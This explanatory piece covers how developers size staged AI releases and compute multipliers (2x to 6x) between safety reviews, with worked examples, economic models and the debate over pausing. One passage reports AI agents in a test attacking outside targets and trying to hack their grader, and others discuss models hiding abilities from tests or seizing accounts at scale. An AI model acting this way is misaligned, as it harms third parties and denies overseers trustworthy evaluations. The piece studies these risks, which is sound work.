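# How to size staged AI releases and compute allocations before each safety review

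## What is being sized, and in what units

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A company that builds one usually releases it in stages, first to its own staff, then perhaps to a few outside customers, and then to anyone who signs up. It may look at test results and usage records before it adds each group. It can also stage training, granting a project more computing power only after examining the last model. A *safety review* is the point in either sequence where people examine the evidence about a model and allow, change or refuse what comes next. A *step* is the increase in access or computing power they allow between one review and the next.

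The size of these steps bears on proposals that two large developers published on 30 November 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) outlined legislation that would include speed limits on AI systems that improve their own successors. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI argued for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) becomes relative to people.

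### From pretraining to general release

Work on a frontier model starts with pretraining, in which a very large computer adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until the model predicts text and other data well. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, described how the developer then uses prompting, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning to bring out abilities latent in the pretrained model. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. Pachocki acknowledges that the line between these phases can blur. He also calls the abilities that emerge from pretraining hard to predict, which is a reason to test early and again later.

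The next stage is *internal deployment*, in which a developer uses its own model before or without releasing it publicly. For example, engineers might have the new model write code for training its successor. A limited release then gives the model to selected outsiders, and a general release opens it to the public. A *phased release* gives a model to successively larger groups, or with successively fewer restrictions. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) calls this gradual or staged release, and describes the time between stages as time to study harms and watch for misuse. Stages can also differ by model size, as when OpenAI released successively larger versions of GPT-2 in 2019.

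A review can take place at any of these points. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), whose contributors included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, set out the original proposal. Before a training run, the developer should test weaker models and try to forecast the results of the planned one. Researchers could then run tests at regular intervals during training, and again before release. Testing should continue after release because users find unforeseen uses and the developer may later connect the model to new tools. The paper proposed that even internal deployment could call for testing first, since a coding assistant might insert subtle flaws into the code of researchers who rely on it. The paper is now dated. It was written in the months after GPT-4, and described the system of outside evaluators and auditors as still under-developed.

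Developers delay the stages separately. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Anthropic moved pretraining of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, postponed full internal deployment of a frontier model, and paused general release of new ones.

The object under review also changes during a staged release. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a model from a system, which contains at least one model along with other parts. Its example is ChatGPT, which combined a GPT model with a content filter. Test results for a bare model may not hold for a system that can also browse the web, so connecting a browser to a model is a separate step even if the weights don't change.

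### The four quantities

A step can increase training compute, capability, exposure or permissions, and the four do not move together.

Compute is the easiest to count. Its unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one piece of arithmetic. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The raw count doesn't reflect better algorithms. *Effective compute* is training compute adjusted for them, so that models trained with different methods can be compared. Suppose last year's method needed 100 units of compute to reach a given quality and this year's needs 50. A new run of 100 units then has an effective compute of 200 in last year's terms. In the first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from 2023, "scaling" likewise covered algorithmic improvements as well as more compute. The adjustment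 matters in practice. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by thezvi, quotes a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, who attributes a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research to gains in compute efficiency.

A *compute multiplier* is the factor by which effective compute may grow before the next review. Under a multiplier of 4x, the figure in an older Anthropic rule, a developer that doubled both its hardware and its efficiency would then need a review. A *compute budget* is a fixed amount or share of compute granted for a purpose, and exceeding it requires new approval. For example, a company might give one training project a tenth of its chips for three months. Unlike a multiplier, a budget does not depend on how much compute the previous model used.

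Capability is what the model can do. Developers measure it by scores on tasks or by a general index. Pachocki proposes perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in data held back from training, with lower scores being better. He admits that it misses advances made after pretraining, because training a model to reason through a problem in writing drastically raises its abilities without changing its perplexity. On thezvi's reading of OpenAI's published graph, pretraining differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and nearly all of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from later training. On that reading, reviewers who looked only at pretraining would have recorded almost no progress over that period.

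*Exposure* is the amount of use a model gets, measured as the number of users multiplied by the requests each sends or the time each spends. A thousand people who each send ten requests a day give a model 10,000 requests of exposure daily. Shevlane and colleagues use the word more broadly, for all of a model's contact with the outside world, but they separate its parts in their list of adjustable deployment features. Under "scale" they list the number of end users, agents running at once, calls per day and applications built on the model.

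Permissions are what the system may do with its abilities. The same list has separate entries for tool use (web browsing, telephone calls, running code, controlling robots, keeping a memory) and for autonomy, which covers how many actions the model can take in a row and whether it carries out tasks or only answers questions. Another entry covers how much access users get, such as whether they can fine-tune the model themselves. Permissions have no natural unit. A developer can count the actions an agent may take before a person must approve, or the accounts it can write to, but can't easily convert one count into the other.

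These measures can differ widely. In a hypothetical example, a developer has finished training a model called Heron and is considering two possible first releases of the same weights.

| | Plan A: 20 companies, full tool access | Plan B: text chat for a million people |
|---|---|---|
| Additional training compute | None | None |
| Capability of the weights | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Use per customer | 500 tasks a day | 5 requests a day |
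| Exposure | 10,000 tasks a day | 5,000,000 requests a day |
| Permissions | Runs code, browses, edits files; up to 200 actions per task without approval | Replies in text |
| Unapproved actions on real systems | Up to 2,000,000 a day | None |

Plan B's exposure is 500 times Plan A's, but Plan A is a much larger step in permissions, so a developer that counted only customers would take Plan A for the cautious choice. Gipiškis and colleagues define risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Exposure seems to affect mostly probability, and permissions mostly severity. If Heron goes badly wrong once in 100,000 requests or tasks, Plan B produces about 50 failures a day, each of them a bad piece of text. Plan A produces about one failure every ten days, but that failure may wipe a company's files.

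It is easy to make the same mistake with internal deployment. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer's framework that takes the "narrower availability" of in-house models into account when assessing them. That is reasonable for exposure, but staff may well connect an in-house model to code and servers that no customer could reach, which would increase its permissions more than any public release would.

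### Steps, thresholds and pauses

A step is the distance between one review and the next, while a *capability threshold* is a measured level of ability beyond which the developer must have further safeguards or evidence. A developer might, for example, require stronger protection against theft of the weights once a model can complete half the tasks in a hacking test. Pachocki's proposal for "common limits" is also a threshold. Developers would agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross it until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a stated milestone. Such a limit sets the point where developers must stop and show they have met a condition, but not how far they may go between reviews before reaching it.

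The *safety buffer* links the two. It is the margin between the test score that triggers the alarm and the score believed dangerous. Suppose Heron's developer thinks a model would be dangerous if it could complete 60% of the tasks in the hacking test, and sets the alarm at 40%. The buffer is 20 points, so the next step has to be smaller than that. If the current model scores 39% and the step could add 25 points, the next model may score 64%, past both the alarm and the danger level, with no review in between.

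The step may have to be smaller still, because test scores depend on *elicitation*, the effort testers make (through fine-tuning, tools and prompts) to bring out the most a model can do. Heron might score 39% when given a plain question and 49% when given a code editor and several attempts. In that case, half the buffer is gone before the next model exists, and the largest safe step shrinks from about 20 points to about 10. In the discussion of *anthropic rewrote its rsp*, a LessWrong post about Anthropic's safety policy, a member of the company's staff acknowledged "significant under-elicitation" in its tests, but argued that the models were far enough from the thresholds that better elicitation would have been unlikely to carry them across. That argument depends entirely on the buffer being wide, and the buffer shrinks as models improve.

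A pause sets the permitted increase to zero until something changes. It can apply to a single stage, as Anthropic's halt to general releases did, or to AI development as a whole. Amodei calls a pause on all AI development infeasible and undesirable and argues for slowing down instead, which here means smaller steps or longer gaps between them. A *waiting period* is the minimum time before a new model may be put to a particular use. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic's waiting period is 14 days before a new frontier model may help improve future ones. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days.

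### The sizing problem

Shevlane and colleagues describe safe deployment as a gradual process in which the developer increases a model's exposure to the world as evidence of its safety accumulates. Some of that evidence comes from evaluation and some from early, small-scale deployment. This description does not specify how much evidence is needed for a given increase in exposure, or what to do when a release is small by one measure and large by another.

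If a step is too large, a problem grows before anyone checks for it. Heron's chat release would produce about 1,500 failures in its first 30 days, and a first review held after a month would come too late to prevent any of them. A step that is too small gives reviewers little evidence. Opening the chat to 100 people for one day yields 500 requests, which have about a 0.5% chance of including a one-in-100,000 failure. A clean record from that day is almost worthless as evidence about such a failure, and the developer has still used a day and the reviewers' time.

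Training involves the same trade-off. Shevlane and colleagues note that some abilities emerge only at greater scale, so a large jump in compute can bring abilities that did not show up in tests on smaller models. Frequent reviews make the jumps smaller but interrupt the use of expensive computers. The paper advises developers to have other useful projects ready for those computers when a run stops, and to avoid firm promises to customers or investors about release dates.

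How large a step a developer can safely take also depends on *rollback*, which means withdrawing a release, or returning users to an earlier version, after a problem is found. If Heron's new version begins to leak private data, the company can switch everyone back to the old one, as long as it runs the model on its own servers. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what such an operator can do after release: monitor, throttle, revoke, patch and retire the model. Once the weights can be downloaded, other people modify them and share the results, and the developer can't recall them. A hosted release can also become an open one by accident. Solaiman recounts that Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model in 2022, and the weights leaked 12 days later. A developer that plans to rely on rollback therefore also has to plan for keeping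 the weights secure.

Shevlane and colleagues also warn that even a restricted, scaled-back deployment could pose extreme risk if the model is capable enough and misaligned enough, meaning that it pursues ends its developers did not intend. For such a model, developers need to size the earlier steps, in training and internal use, because choosing between 20 customers and a million comes too late.

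## The case for small steps and the objections to it

In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI made an early case for iterative deployment, which means releasing AI in steps and learning from each one. It also raised the idea of limiting how fast training compute grows. In December 2023, OpenAI wrote in its Preparedness Framework, a policy on testing models for catastrophic risks, that "we need to continue learning through iterative deployment". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted this passage in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*. He saw big advantages in iterative deployment but worried that it would fail in the most dangerous situations, when progress is sudden and past releases are a poor guide.

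The argument for small steps has five premises:

1. Nobody can fully predict a model's hazards before people use it.
2. The harm from an unnoticed hazard grows with the size of the step.
3. Many problems appear at small scale first.
4. The developer can reverse a small step.
5. The delay costs less than the harm it avoids.

A developer that accepts all five premises should take many small steps and look carefully after each one. But every premise has exceptions, and these affect which steps have to be small and which should not be taken at all.

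### Hazards that only use reveals

Some harms depend on how people respond to a model, so a developer can't find them by testing the model alone. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of work by the economist Joshua Gans, gives misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as examples. The underlying paper, *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024), explains that laboratory tests can detect direct effects but miss what happens once people adapt. A new social media algorithm may look harmless in a short trial but change behaviour broadly after release.

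Other hazards should be identified before release. A developer that wants to know whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon should have specialists test this in a secure setting, because finding out from a customer's use of the model would be too late. Gans points out that screening before use is already common for drugs, medical treatments and buildings, and that it works when the product behaves in the world as it did in the test. The premise therefore supports small releases for hazards that arise from human behaviour, as long as society can tolerate a few failures, but it doesn't justify skipping tests before release.

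### How harm grows with the step

Harm from ordinary failures, like the bad outputs in Heron's chat release, grows roughly in line with exposure. The premise is less accurate for harms that a single person can cause. Suppose one user in a million would use a model to attack a power grid. A release to 10,000 people has about a 1% chance of including such a person, and a release to a million has about a 63% chance. The smaller release makes an attack less likely, but it doesn't reduce the damage if one happens.

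A sudden jump in capability is a bigger problem, because it can happen within a step that looked small. *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*, an undated talk summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes roughly half of recent AI progress to software, meaning better algorithms, data and tools. The speaker thinks software progress might become ten times faster once AI can fully automate AI research, possibly just as very dangerous abilities arrive. In round numbers, if hardware and software now each contribute one unit of progress a year, the total would rise from two units a year to eleven, and the progress between six-monthly reviews would rise from one unit to five and a half. A limit on raw computing power wouldn't account for the faster software progress. The talk also lists bottlenecks that might prevent the speed-up, such as the cost of experiments and of retraining models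 from scratch, but treats none of them as decisive.

Small steps in compute can't rule out such a jump, but a developer can avoid increasing everything at once. After training a somewhat larger model, it can keep the model off the internet and away from customers until testers have finished, so that an unexpected ability first appears where it can do little harm.

### Warnings at small scale

An incident in the summer of 2026 shows that a serious problem can appear before it becomes catastrophic. During a test, a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face and other targets without being asked to, and tried to hack into the program grading their work. The incident hurt no one and cost little. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that a more capable swarm with similar motives could have done catastrophic damage. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a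 swarm could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers), costing perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars.

The incident only partly supports the premise. It warned developers at a lower level of capability, but the warning came through an attack on outsiders. The agents' interest in the grader is also a reason to doubt future warnings, because a model that can interfere with a test can also hide what the test is meant to detect. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* raises this possibility, and also the simpler one that even a skilled team of testers will get less out of a model than users across the internet will after release. Reviewers therefore have to assume that users will go further than the testers did.

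Light use can mislead reviewers in the same way. An agent might behave well until it controls 1,000 accounts, when seizing more becomes worthwhile. Trials with 10 and 100 accounts would show no problem. Other problems arise only when many agents interact, so a trial with one agent would miss them even if no agent had a bad motive.

Repeated uneventful steps can create false confidence. Suppose reviewers start with a 20% belief that a model has a serious flaw, and each step has a 10% chance of exposing the flaw if it exists. After ten clean steps, their belief should fall to about 8%. But if the flaw could not have appeared at that scale, their belief should still be 20%. The record looks the same in both cases, and staff who have watched ten smooth releases will find it hard to accept that in the second case they are no evidence of safety. Reviewers can partly address this by writing down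 before each step which problems it could reveal, and counting a clean result as evidence against only those problems. This doesn't help with problems that nobody thought of.

### Undoing a step

Withdrawing a hosted model does not undo everything that people did with it. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, give the example of language models in secondary schools, where it may be impossible to roll back their use even after it is clear that they harm learning. Knowledge is even harder to withdraw, because someone who has learned from a model how to make a weapon still knows how after the model is switched off.

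Small steps also offer less protection when harm takes longer to appear than the time between reviews. Suppose a developer gives a tutoring system to 100 classrooms and doubles the number every two weeks, and the system damages learning in a way that shows up only in exams six months later. By then the developer has doubled the release 13 times, to about 819,000 classrooms. The developer could have reversed any of those steps within an hour, but the reviews came too early to detect the damage.

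The developer could lengthen the intervals to match the slowest harm it is seriously worried about. For the tutoring system, that would mean one doubling every six months, which few companies would accept for every product. A less restrictive option is to admit most users at the normal pace but cap the risky use (here, the number of classrooms) until the exam results arrive. The case for small steps is strongest for harms that appear quickly and end when the developer shuts the model off. For other harms, a small step limits how many people are affected, but the harm may not be reversible.

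### The cost of waiting

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström illustrates the case for accepting delay with a taxi ride. The driver offers to jump a lifting bridge, which would save five minutes but carries a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. For a passenger with 40 years left to live, that risk shortens life by almost five months on average, so waiting is an easy choice.

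The trade-off isn't always so lopsided for AI, because delay can also kill people. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If a research model would save 100 lives a week, a two-week review means 200 people die whom it would have saved. The review is still worth holding if it removes a one-in-1,000 chance of an accident that would kill more than 200,000 people, but not if the worst likely outcome is some bad text. The premise can therefore hold for one of a company's models but not another, so a developer that applies the same waiting time to both will wait too long or not long enough for at least one of them.

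A developer that waits risks falling behind its rivals. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, that models a race between two developers. The outcome depends on the gap between them, the advantage of winning, the harm from losing control of AI, and how sure they are that the prize exists. Both may pause, both may race, both may want to pause but fear that the other won't, or the leader may pause while the laggard sprints. In the model, a sprinting laggard stops if it becomes more afraid of catastrophe, but not if its chip supply shrinks.

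The usual answer is coordination, which needs a way to check compliance. According to Scientific American, Anthropic said that a pause would hold only if the leading laboratories took part and could credibly show that they had slowed. The New Indian Express objects that, from outside, a data centre where an AI model is training its successor looks exactly like one where it is answering users' questions. Amodei proposes placing independent evaluators inside the companies, with access like that of employees, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* reported. Small steps also require less trust than a pause. If a release has six steps and each review takes five days, a developer that complies while its rival cheats loses a month.

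### The overhang argument

Opponents of pauses argue that pausing may lead to a larger jump in capability later. While training is paused, factories keep making chips and researchers keep finding better methods. When training resumes, a developer can use all of these at once. This unused potential is called an overhang.

Suppose the effective compute available for a training run grows 4x a year. A developer that trains a new model every six months takes steps of 2x. If it stops for two years and then uses all the compute available, its next step is 16x, with no intermediate models to study. A pause meant to reduce risk would then lead to the kind of large step that reviewers most want to avoid.

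The argument works best against pauses that expire without limiting what comes next. A rule that caps each step at 2x still applies after the two years, so the developer has to train and review four models in turn before it catches up. With chips sitting idle, the developer would be under pressure to rush those reviews or drop the cap, and a rival outside the rule could make the whole jump immediately. A cap on steps reduces the overhang among the developers it covers, but perhaps worsens it if a powerful developer is not covered.

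Whether the wait was worthwhile also depends on how people used it. If two years produced much better monitoring, a 16x step might be safer than four 2x steps taken without that monitoring. Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling later ones. He thinks today's models are worth studying, so added time is more valuable now.

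Secrecy can also create an overhang. If a company improves a model privately for a year and then releases it, the public gets a year of progress in one day. This is an argument for frequent small releases, even for a developer that has trained its models in careful steps.

### Three economic models

Economists have formalised parts of this argument, and reached different advice about speed. Acemoglu and Lensman imagine an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have widespread harmful uses, which they call a disaster. The damage is proportional to the technology's capability, and some sectors that have switched can't switch back. Let μ be the belief that a disaster is coming and λ the yearly rate at which it would arrive if it is. Every quiet year then lowers the belief:

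dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

Their example starts with μ at 20% and λ at 0.05, so that a disaster, if there is one, takes 20 years to arrive on average. After 20 quiet years the belief has fallen to about 8%, and after 40 to about 3%. A sector *i* should switch when

αQ_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) − (α − δ_i)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)]

The left side is the extra output from switching today, where Q_O and Q_N are the quality of the old and new technologies and α measures how well the new one suits the sector. On the right, μλη is the yearly chance that a disaster strikes and the sector can't switch back (η is the chance of being stuck). The bracket is the sector's permanent loss in that case, which consists of the old technology's output and the amount by which the damage δ_i exceeds the benefit α. The growth rates g and the discount rate ρ convert these future losses to a present value.

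The best path starts with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage and speeds up as confidence grows. If the new technology grows 2.6% a year and the old one 2%, full adoption takes about 40 years. If the new one grows 3.8% a year, adoption takes almost 60. By the formula above, the faster technology gets its first users sooner, around year 9 instead of year 18, but spreads to the dangerous sectors later. Faster growth makes a disaster worse, and it also makes the distant future so valuable that a short delay matters little. Private firms that bear only part of the damage adopt too early, and possibly in the wrong order. The paper urges caution about its assumptions, and nobody should apply periods of decades to a chatbot release. The general pattern of small first steps that grow as evidence comes in is more useful.

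In this model, evidence comes with time whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans drops that assumption and has a planner choose how widely to adopt AI in each of two periods. If AI is harmful, the chance of finding out in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted it, so the planner learns nothing if no one adopts it.

For example, suppose full adoption brings a benefit of 1, a harmful AI causes damage of 4, and there is a 26% chance that AI is harmful. Full adoption for one period has an expected value of 1 − 0.26 × 4 = −0.04, a small loss, but it also reveals whether AI is harmful. There is a 74% chance that AI proves harmless and brings a benefit of 1 in the second period. If the planner values the second period at 90% of the first, that chance is worth about 0.67 today. If the planner can withdraw a harmful AI, adopting it everywhere at once is worth about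 0.63 in total, and no smaller first step does better.

The answer changes if adoption is permanent. With the same numbers, full adoption now loses money on average, and the best first step covers a little under half of the economy. These figures follow from the payoffs in Gans's 2024 manuscript, but the threshold formulas printed there do not. His general results compare each case with one in which the planner cannot learn. "Optimistic" here means the expected benefit exceeds the expected damage.

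| Source of evidence | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Faster | Slower if optimistic, faster if pessimistic |
| Laboratory work or time | No change | Slower if optimistic, no change if pessimistic |

Gans's case for speed depends on a small release yielding proportionally little information. This assumption is doubtful for common software failures. Heron's chat service would receive 50,000 requests a day from 1% of its million users, so its one-in-100,000 failure should turn up within about two days. Releasing to everyone would reveal the failure sooner but harm many more people. The assumption fits society-wide effects better, such as changes in schools or employment, which a 1% trial may not produce at all.

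Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, drop the assumption that everyone sees the same evidence. In their model, a developer raises the level of a technology, for example by using more training compute, and privately learns whether the technology is beneficial. The developer can't undo an increase. The regulator doesn't know what, if anything, the developer will learn, so it looks for the rule with the best worst-case result.

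Under that rule, the developer pays a fixed fee and can then experiment up to a hard quota. The regulator adds no further tax before the quota, so that a developer who receives bad news has a strong incentive to act on it. The developer always prefers more development than the regulator does, so whenever the developer wants to stop, the regulator does too. The quota addresses what Koh and Sanguanmoo call weak optimism, when the developer is hopeful enough to continue but the regulator, with the same belief, would stop.

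For example, suppose a developer gains 1 from each unit of development if the technology is safe and loses 1 if it is harmful. If the developer believes the technology is 60% likely to be safe, it expects to gain 0.2 from each further unit, so it never stops. Society shares these gains and losses, but if the technology is harmful it also loses 0.1 times the square of the number of units. At the same 60% probability, society's expected payoff is highest at 2.5 units, zero at 5 and -90 at 50. The paper's rule would set the quota at 5 units, where the combined expected payoff of the developer and society is highest, and the fee at 1, which transfers the developer's expected gain to the regulator.

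In the worst case without a quota, nothing goes wrong for a long time. Each period without an incident makes the developer just confident enough to continue, and the eventual loss can be unlimited. This is the false-confidence objection in mathematical form. The regulator may adjust the quota as it learns, but only based on its own beliefs, because the quota is meant to guard against the developer's confidence. In practice, this is a reason to give outside reviewers their own access to evidence.

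The three models disagree mainly about where evidence comes from and who gets it. Acemoglu and Lensman recommend waiting because the danger becomes clear with time alone. Gans recommends use because only use reveals the danger, though with more caution when adoption is permanent. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, the developer learns by building, so slowing it down before the quota only hinders that learning. A real developer faces all three situations. It can look for weapons-related abilities in a laboratory, it needs users to find out how people come to rely on a chatbot, and its own staff will usually know more than any regulator.

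### Stopping instead of slowing

The case for small steps assumes that careful people can see danger coming. Häggström (2026) doubts this in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, published on 2 December. He compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, with no idea where the edge is. He argues that slowing to 50 km/h would not avert the danger, so the driver has to stop. He thinks Anthropic's offer is closer to slowing to 85 km/h. If six more generations of models remain before AI escapes human control, a 14-day wait for each adds only 84 days.

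Whether small steps help depends on how far ahead the warning signs begin. Suppose a model becomes uncontrollable at some unknown score on a capability test, and warning signs appear over the 10 points before it. A developer that moves 5 points at a time will always hold a review within that range, while one that moves 20 points at a time will do so only about half the time. If there are no warning signs, a developer taking small steps will still reach the uncontrollable score, just later. Small steps also fail if the signs appear and the developer continues anyway.

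Amodei replies that slowing down gives researchers time to see better. He believes that an extra year or two spent on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. If there are six generations, as Häggström counts, the 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei wants legislation to require would add up to 12 to 18 months, which is within that range. Häggström complains that Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait unless its competitors do.

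Amodei rejects stopping altogether because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, because the benefits are large, and because he believes safe development is possible. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Häggström argues that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay or avoid doing so, whatever its rivals do. He supports Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness (SURA), which Scott Alexander has argued against and Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin have defended.

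A developer that stopped unilaterally would lose its lead and leave its rivals free to continue. The Leuven race model offers some support for the awareness half of the proposal, since the model's laggards stop when they fear catastrophe more, and a leading company that gave up its business would be a striking signal. The public letter of March 2023, in which more than 1,000 researchers and executives called for a six-month pause, had no discernible effect, according to a guest feature in Business and Finance. But the signatories were mostly asking other people to stop, so the letter is weak evidence of what would happen if a leading developer stopped.

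## Training compute between reviews: the 2x, 3x, 4x and 6x rules

A developer can limit how much training happens between safety tests by retesting a model each time its effective compute has grown by a fixed factor. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a 2023 paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, suggested that standards could discourage large jumps between models, and define a "large jump" as a multiple of the compute used to train the largest model known to be safe. Three developers published roughly this kind of rule between September 2023 and May 2024, and all three have since replaced their rules.

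### The published rules

Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, required new tests after every 4x growth in effective compute or every three months of improvements made after pretraining. The October 2024 revision kept the 4x threshold but lengthened the three months to six. The May 2025 version required a comprehensive assessment when a model was "notably more capable" than the last one assessed that way. It defined this as "4x or more in Effective Compute" on automated tests in risky subjects, or when "six months' worth of finetuning and other capability elicitation methods have accumulated". Anthropic used elapsed time for the second condition because it had no better way to estimate the effect of those methods.

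In December 2023, OpenAI (2023) promised to run its evaluations often enough to catch any non-trivial change in capability, including "whenever there is a >2x effective compute increase or major algorithmic breakthrough". It set no maximum time between tests, although its Preparedness team was to send the company's leaders and board a monthly report. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024, aimed for tests after every 6x increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. A 2025 standards profile from the University of California, Berkeley, advised developers to limit each increase in compute to about three times the previous level.

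| Source | Date | Factor | Time limit | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | 4x | 3 months | New tests |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | More than 2x | None | New tests |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | 6x | 3 months | New tests |
| Anthropic | October 2024 | 4x | 6 months | New tests |
| Berkeley profile | 2025 | About 3x | – | Limit on each increase |

The baseline matters as much as the growth factor. Anthropic counted from the last model it had fully assessed, so two successive 2x increases would together trigger a review. Anderljung and colleagues would count from the largest model known to be safe, so a developer could not use a model whose review was inconclusive as the baseline for another jump.

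The factor also depends on how the developer measures effective compute. Under Anthropic's definition, a K-fold increase means that the new model does as well on relevant tasks as the baseline would have done with K times the training compute. To estimate K, a developer can train a series of small models with the old method and plot how their error falls as compute grows. Suppose the error falls by 0.02 with each doubling, and the new model's error is 0.04 below the baseline's. The improvement equals two doublings of compute, so K is 4, whether it came from more chips or better algorithms. Anthropic called the measurement an open research question and said it might switch to another metric.

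### How many reviews a multiplier requires

If a developer reviews a model each time effective compute grows by a factor m, then after n reviews it can have grown by mⁿ. To cover total growth of R, the developer needs mⁿ to be at least R, which gives

n = ln R / ln m, rounded up.

For growth of 100x (R = 100), the formula gives the following figures. The count includes a review of the finished model at 100x.

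| Multiplier | ln 100 / ln m | Reviews | Months between reviews if growth is 35x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 6.6 | 7 | 2.3 |
| 3x | 4.2 | 5 | 3.7 |
| 4x | 3.3 | 4 | 4.7 |
| 6x | 2.6 | 3 | 6.0 |

The last column uses Anthropic's rough estimate of average yearly growth from 2018 to early 2024. The estimate is the product of 4.2x from additional compute, 2.8x from better algorithms and 3x from improvements after pretraining. The 3x figure is an informal guess.

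Lowering the multiplier from 6x to 2x cuts the maximum step by two-thirds but adds only four reviews over a hundredfold increase in compute, from three to seven. A developer can also reduce its largest step without adding reviews by spacing them evenly. Under a 6x rule, the three reviews would come at 6x, 36x and 100x the starting compute, so the last step would be only 2.8x. Spacing them about 4.6x apart instead would reduce the largest step from 6x to about 4.6x.

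The formula gives the number of reviews but not their timing. Suppose the developer of Heron trains a successor for 128 days at a steady rate, using the same method, and the new model matches Heron's compute on day 8. A 4x rule would require reviews on days 32 and 128, leaving 96 days and three-quarters of the run's compute without a scheduled review in between. A 2x rule would add reviews on days 16 and 64, but the last interval would still take up half the run, when the model was most capable. This is a reason to add a time limit to any multiplier, as Anthropic and Google DeepMind did, though three or six months would be too long to help in this example.

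### The buffer must cover the whole step

The safety buffer can also be expressed as a factor of effective compute. A buffer of 6x means that the test raises the alarm at a level from which a model would need six times the effective compute to become dangerous. The worst case is a model that scores just below the alarm. The developer then takes a full step before testing again, and three things can use up the buffer in the meantime: the growth m allowed by the rule, any gain p from later training that the compute measure misses, and the ability e that the testers failed to bring out. If B is the buffer, the next model is still below the dangerous level at its review only if

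m × p × e < B.

Anthropic's first policy combined a 4x step with a 6x buffer, which leaves a factor of 1.5 for everything else. With the same buffer, a 3x step leaves a factor of 2, a 2x step leaves a factor of 3, and a 6x step leaves no margin. A developer that wants to use a 6x step therefore needs a buffer well above 6x, which means triggering the alarm for much weaker models and probably stopping for more false alarms.

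The time limit determines how large p can get. If improvements after pretraining are worth 3x a year, as Anthropic guessed, three months of them are worth about 1.3x and six months about 1.7x. A model just under both limits in the 2023 policy could have gained 4 × 1.3, or 5.3x, which is just within the 6x buffer. Under the October 2024 limits, the same calculation gives 6.9x, which exceeds it. These are worst cases, and most models would reach one limit well before the other. But a developer that doubles its time limit and keeps the same buffer is accepting more risk.

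In the same revision, Anthropic dropped the 6x buffer and a requirement to use 1% of compute for elicitation. It now asked testers to match the effort that real adversaries would make, and to estimate informally how the next round of training would change the results. Anthropic explained that specific methods go out of date, and that the science of evaluation was too immature to support a precise buffer. This is a fair description of the difficulty, but dropping the buffer removed the number that had made the 4x step defensible, and without it outsiders can't work out whether a 4x step is too large.

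Elicitation is the hardest of the three terms to bound, partly because e can grow after the review, for example when a customer writes better tools than the testers had. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) therefore treats any one round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. If a model deliberately did worse on tests than in real use, OpenAI would find a way to overcome this or assume a cautious upper bound for the model's true score.

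The inequality also suggests that the step should shrink as a model approaches a threshold. Suppose reviewers think Heron is 3x away from a dangerous level, and allow a factor of 1.2 for later training and 1.5 for weak elicitation. The next step must then be smaller than 3 / (1.2 × 1.5), or about 1.7x. A fixed 4x rule would allow this model the same step as one that was 50x away. In a May 2025 footnote, Anthropic said that if a model was just below a threshold, its Responsible Scaling Officer could limit further training to less than the default 4x until stronger safeguards were in place. The officer was not required to do this, and had no formula for setting the lower limit.

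### Why 4x, and what happens at 3x

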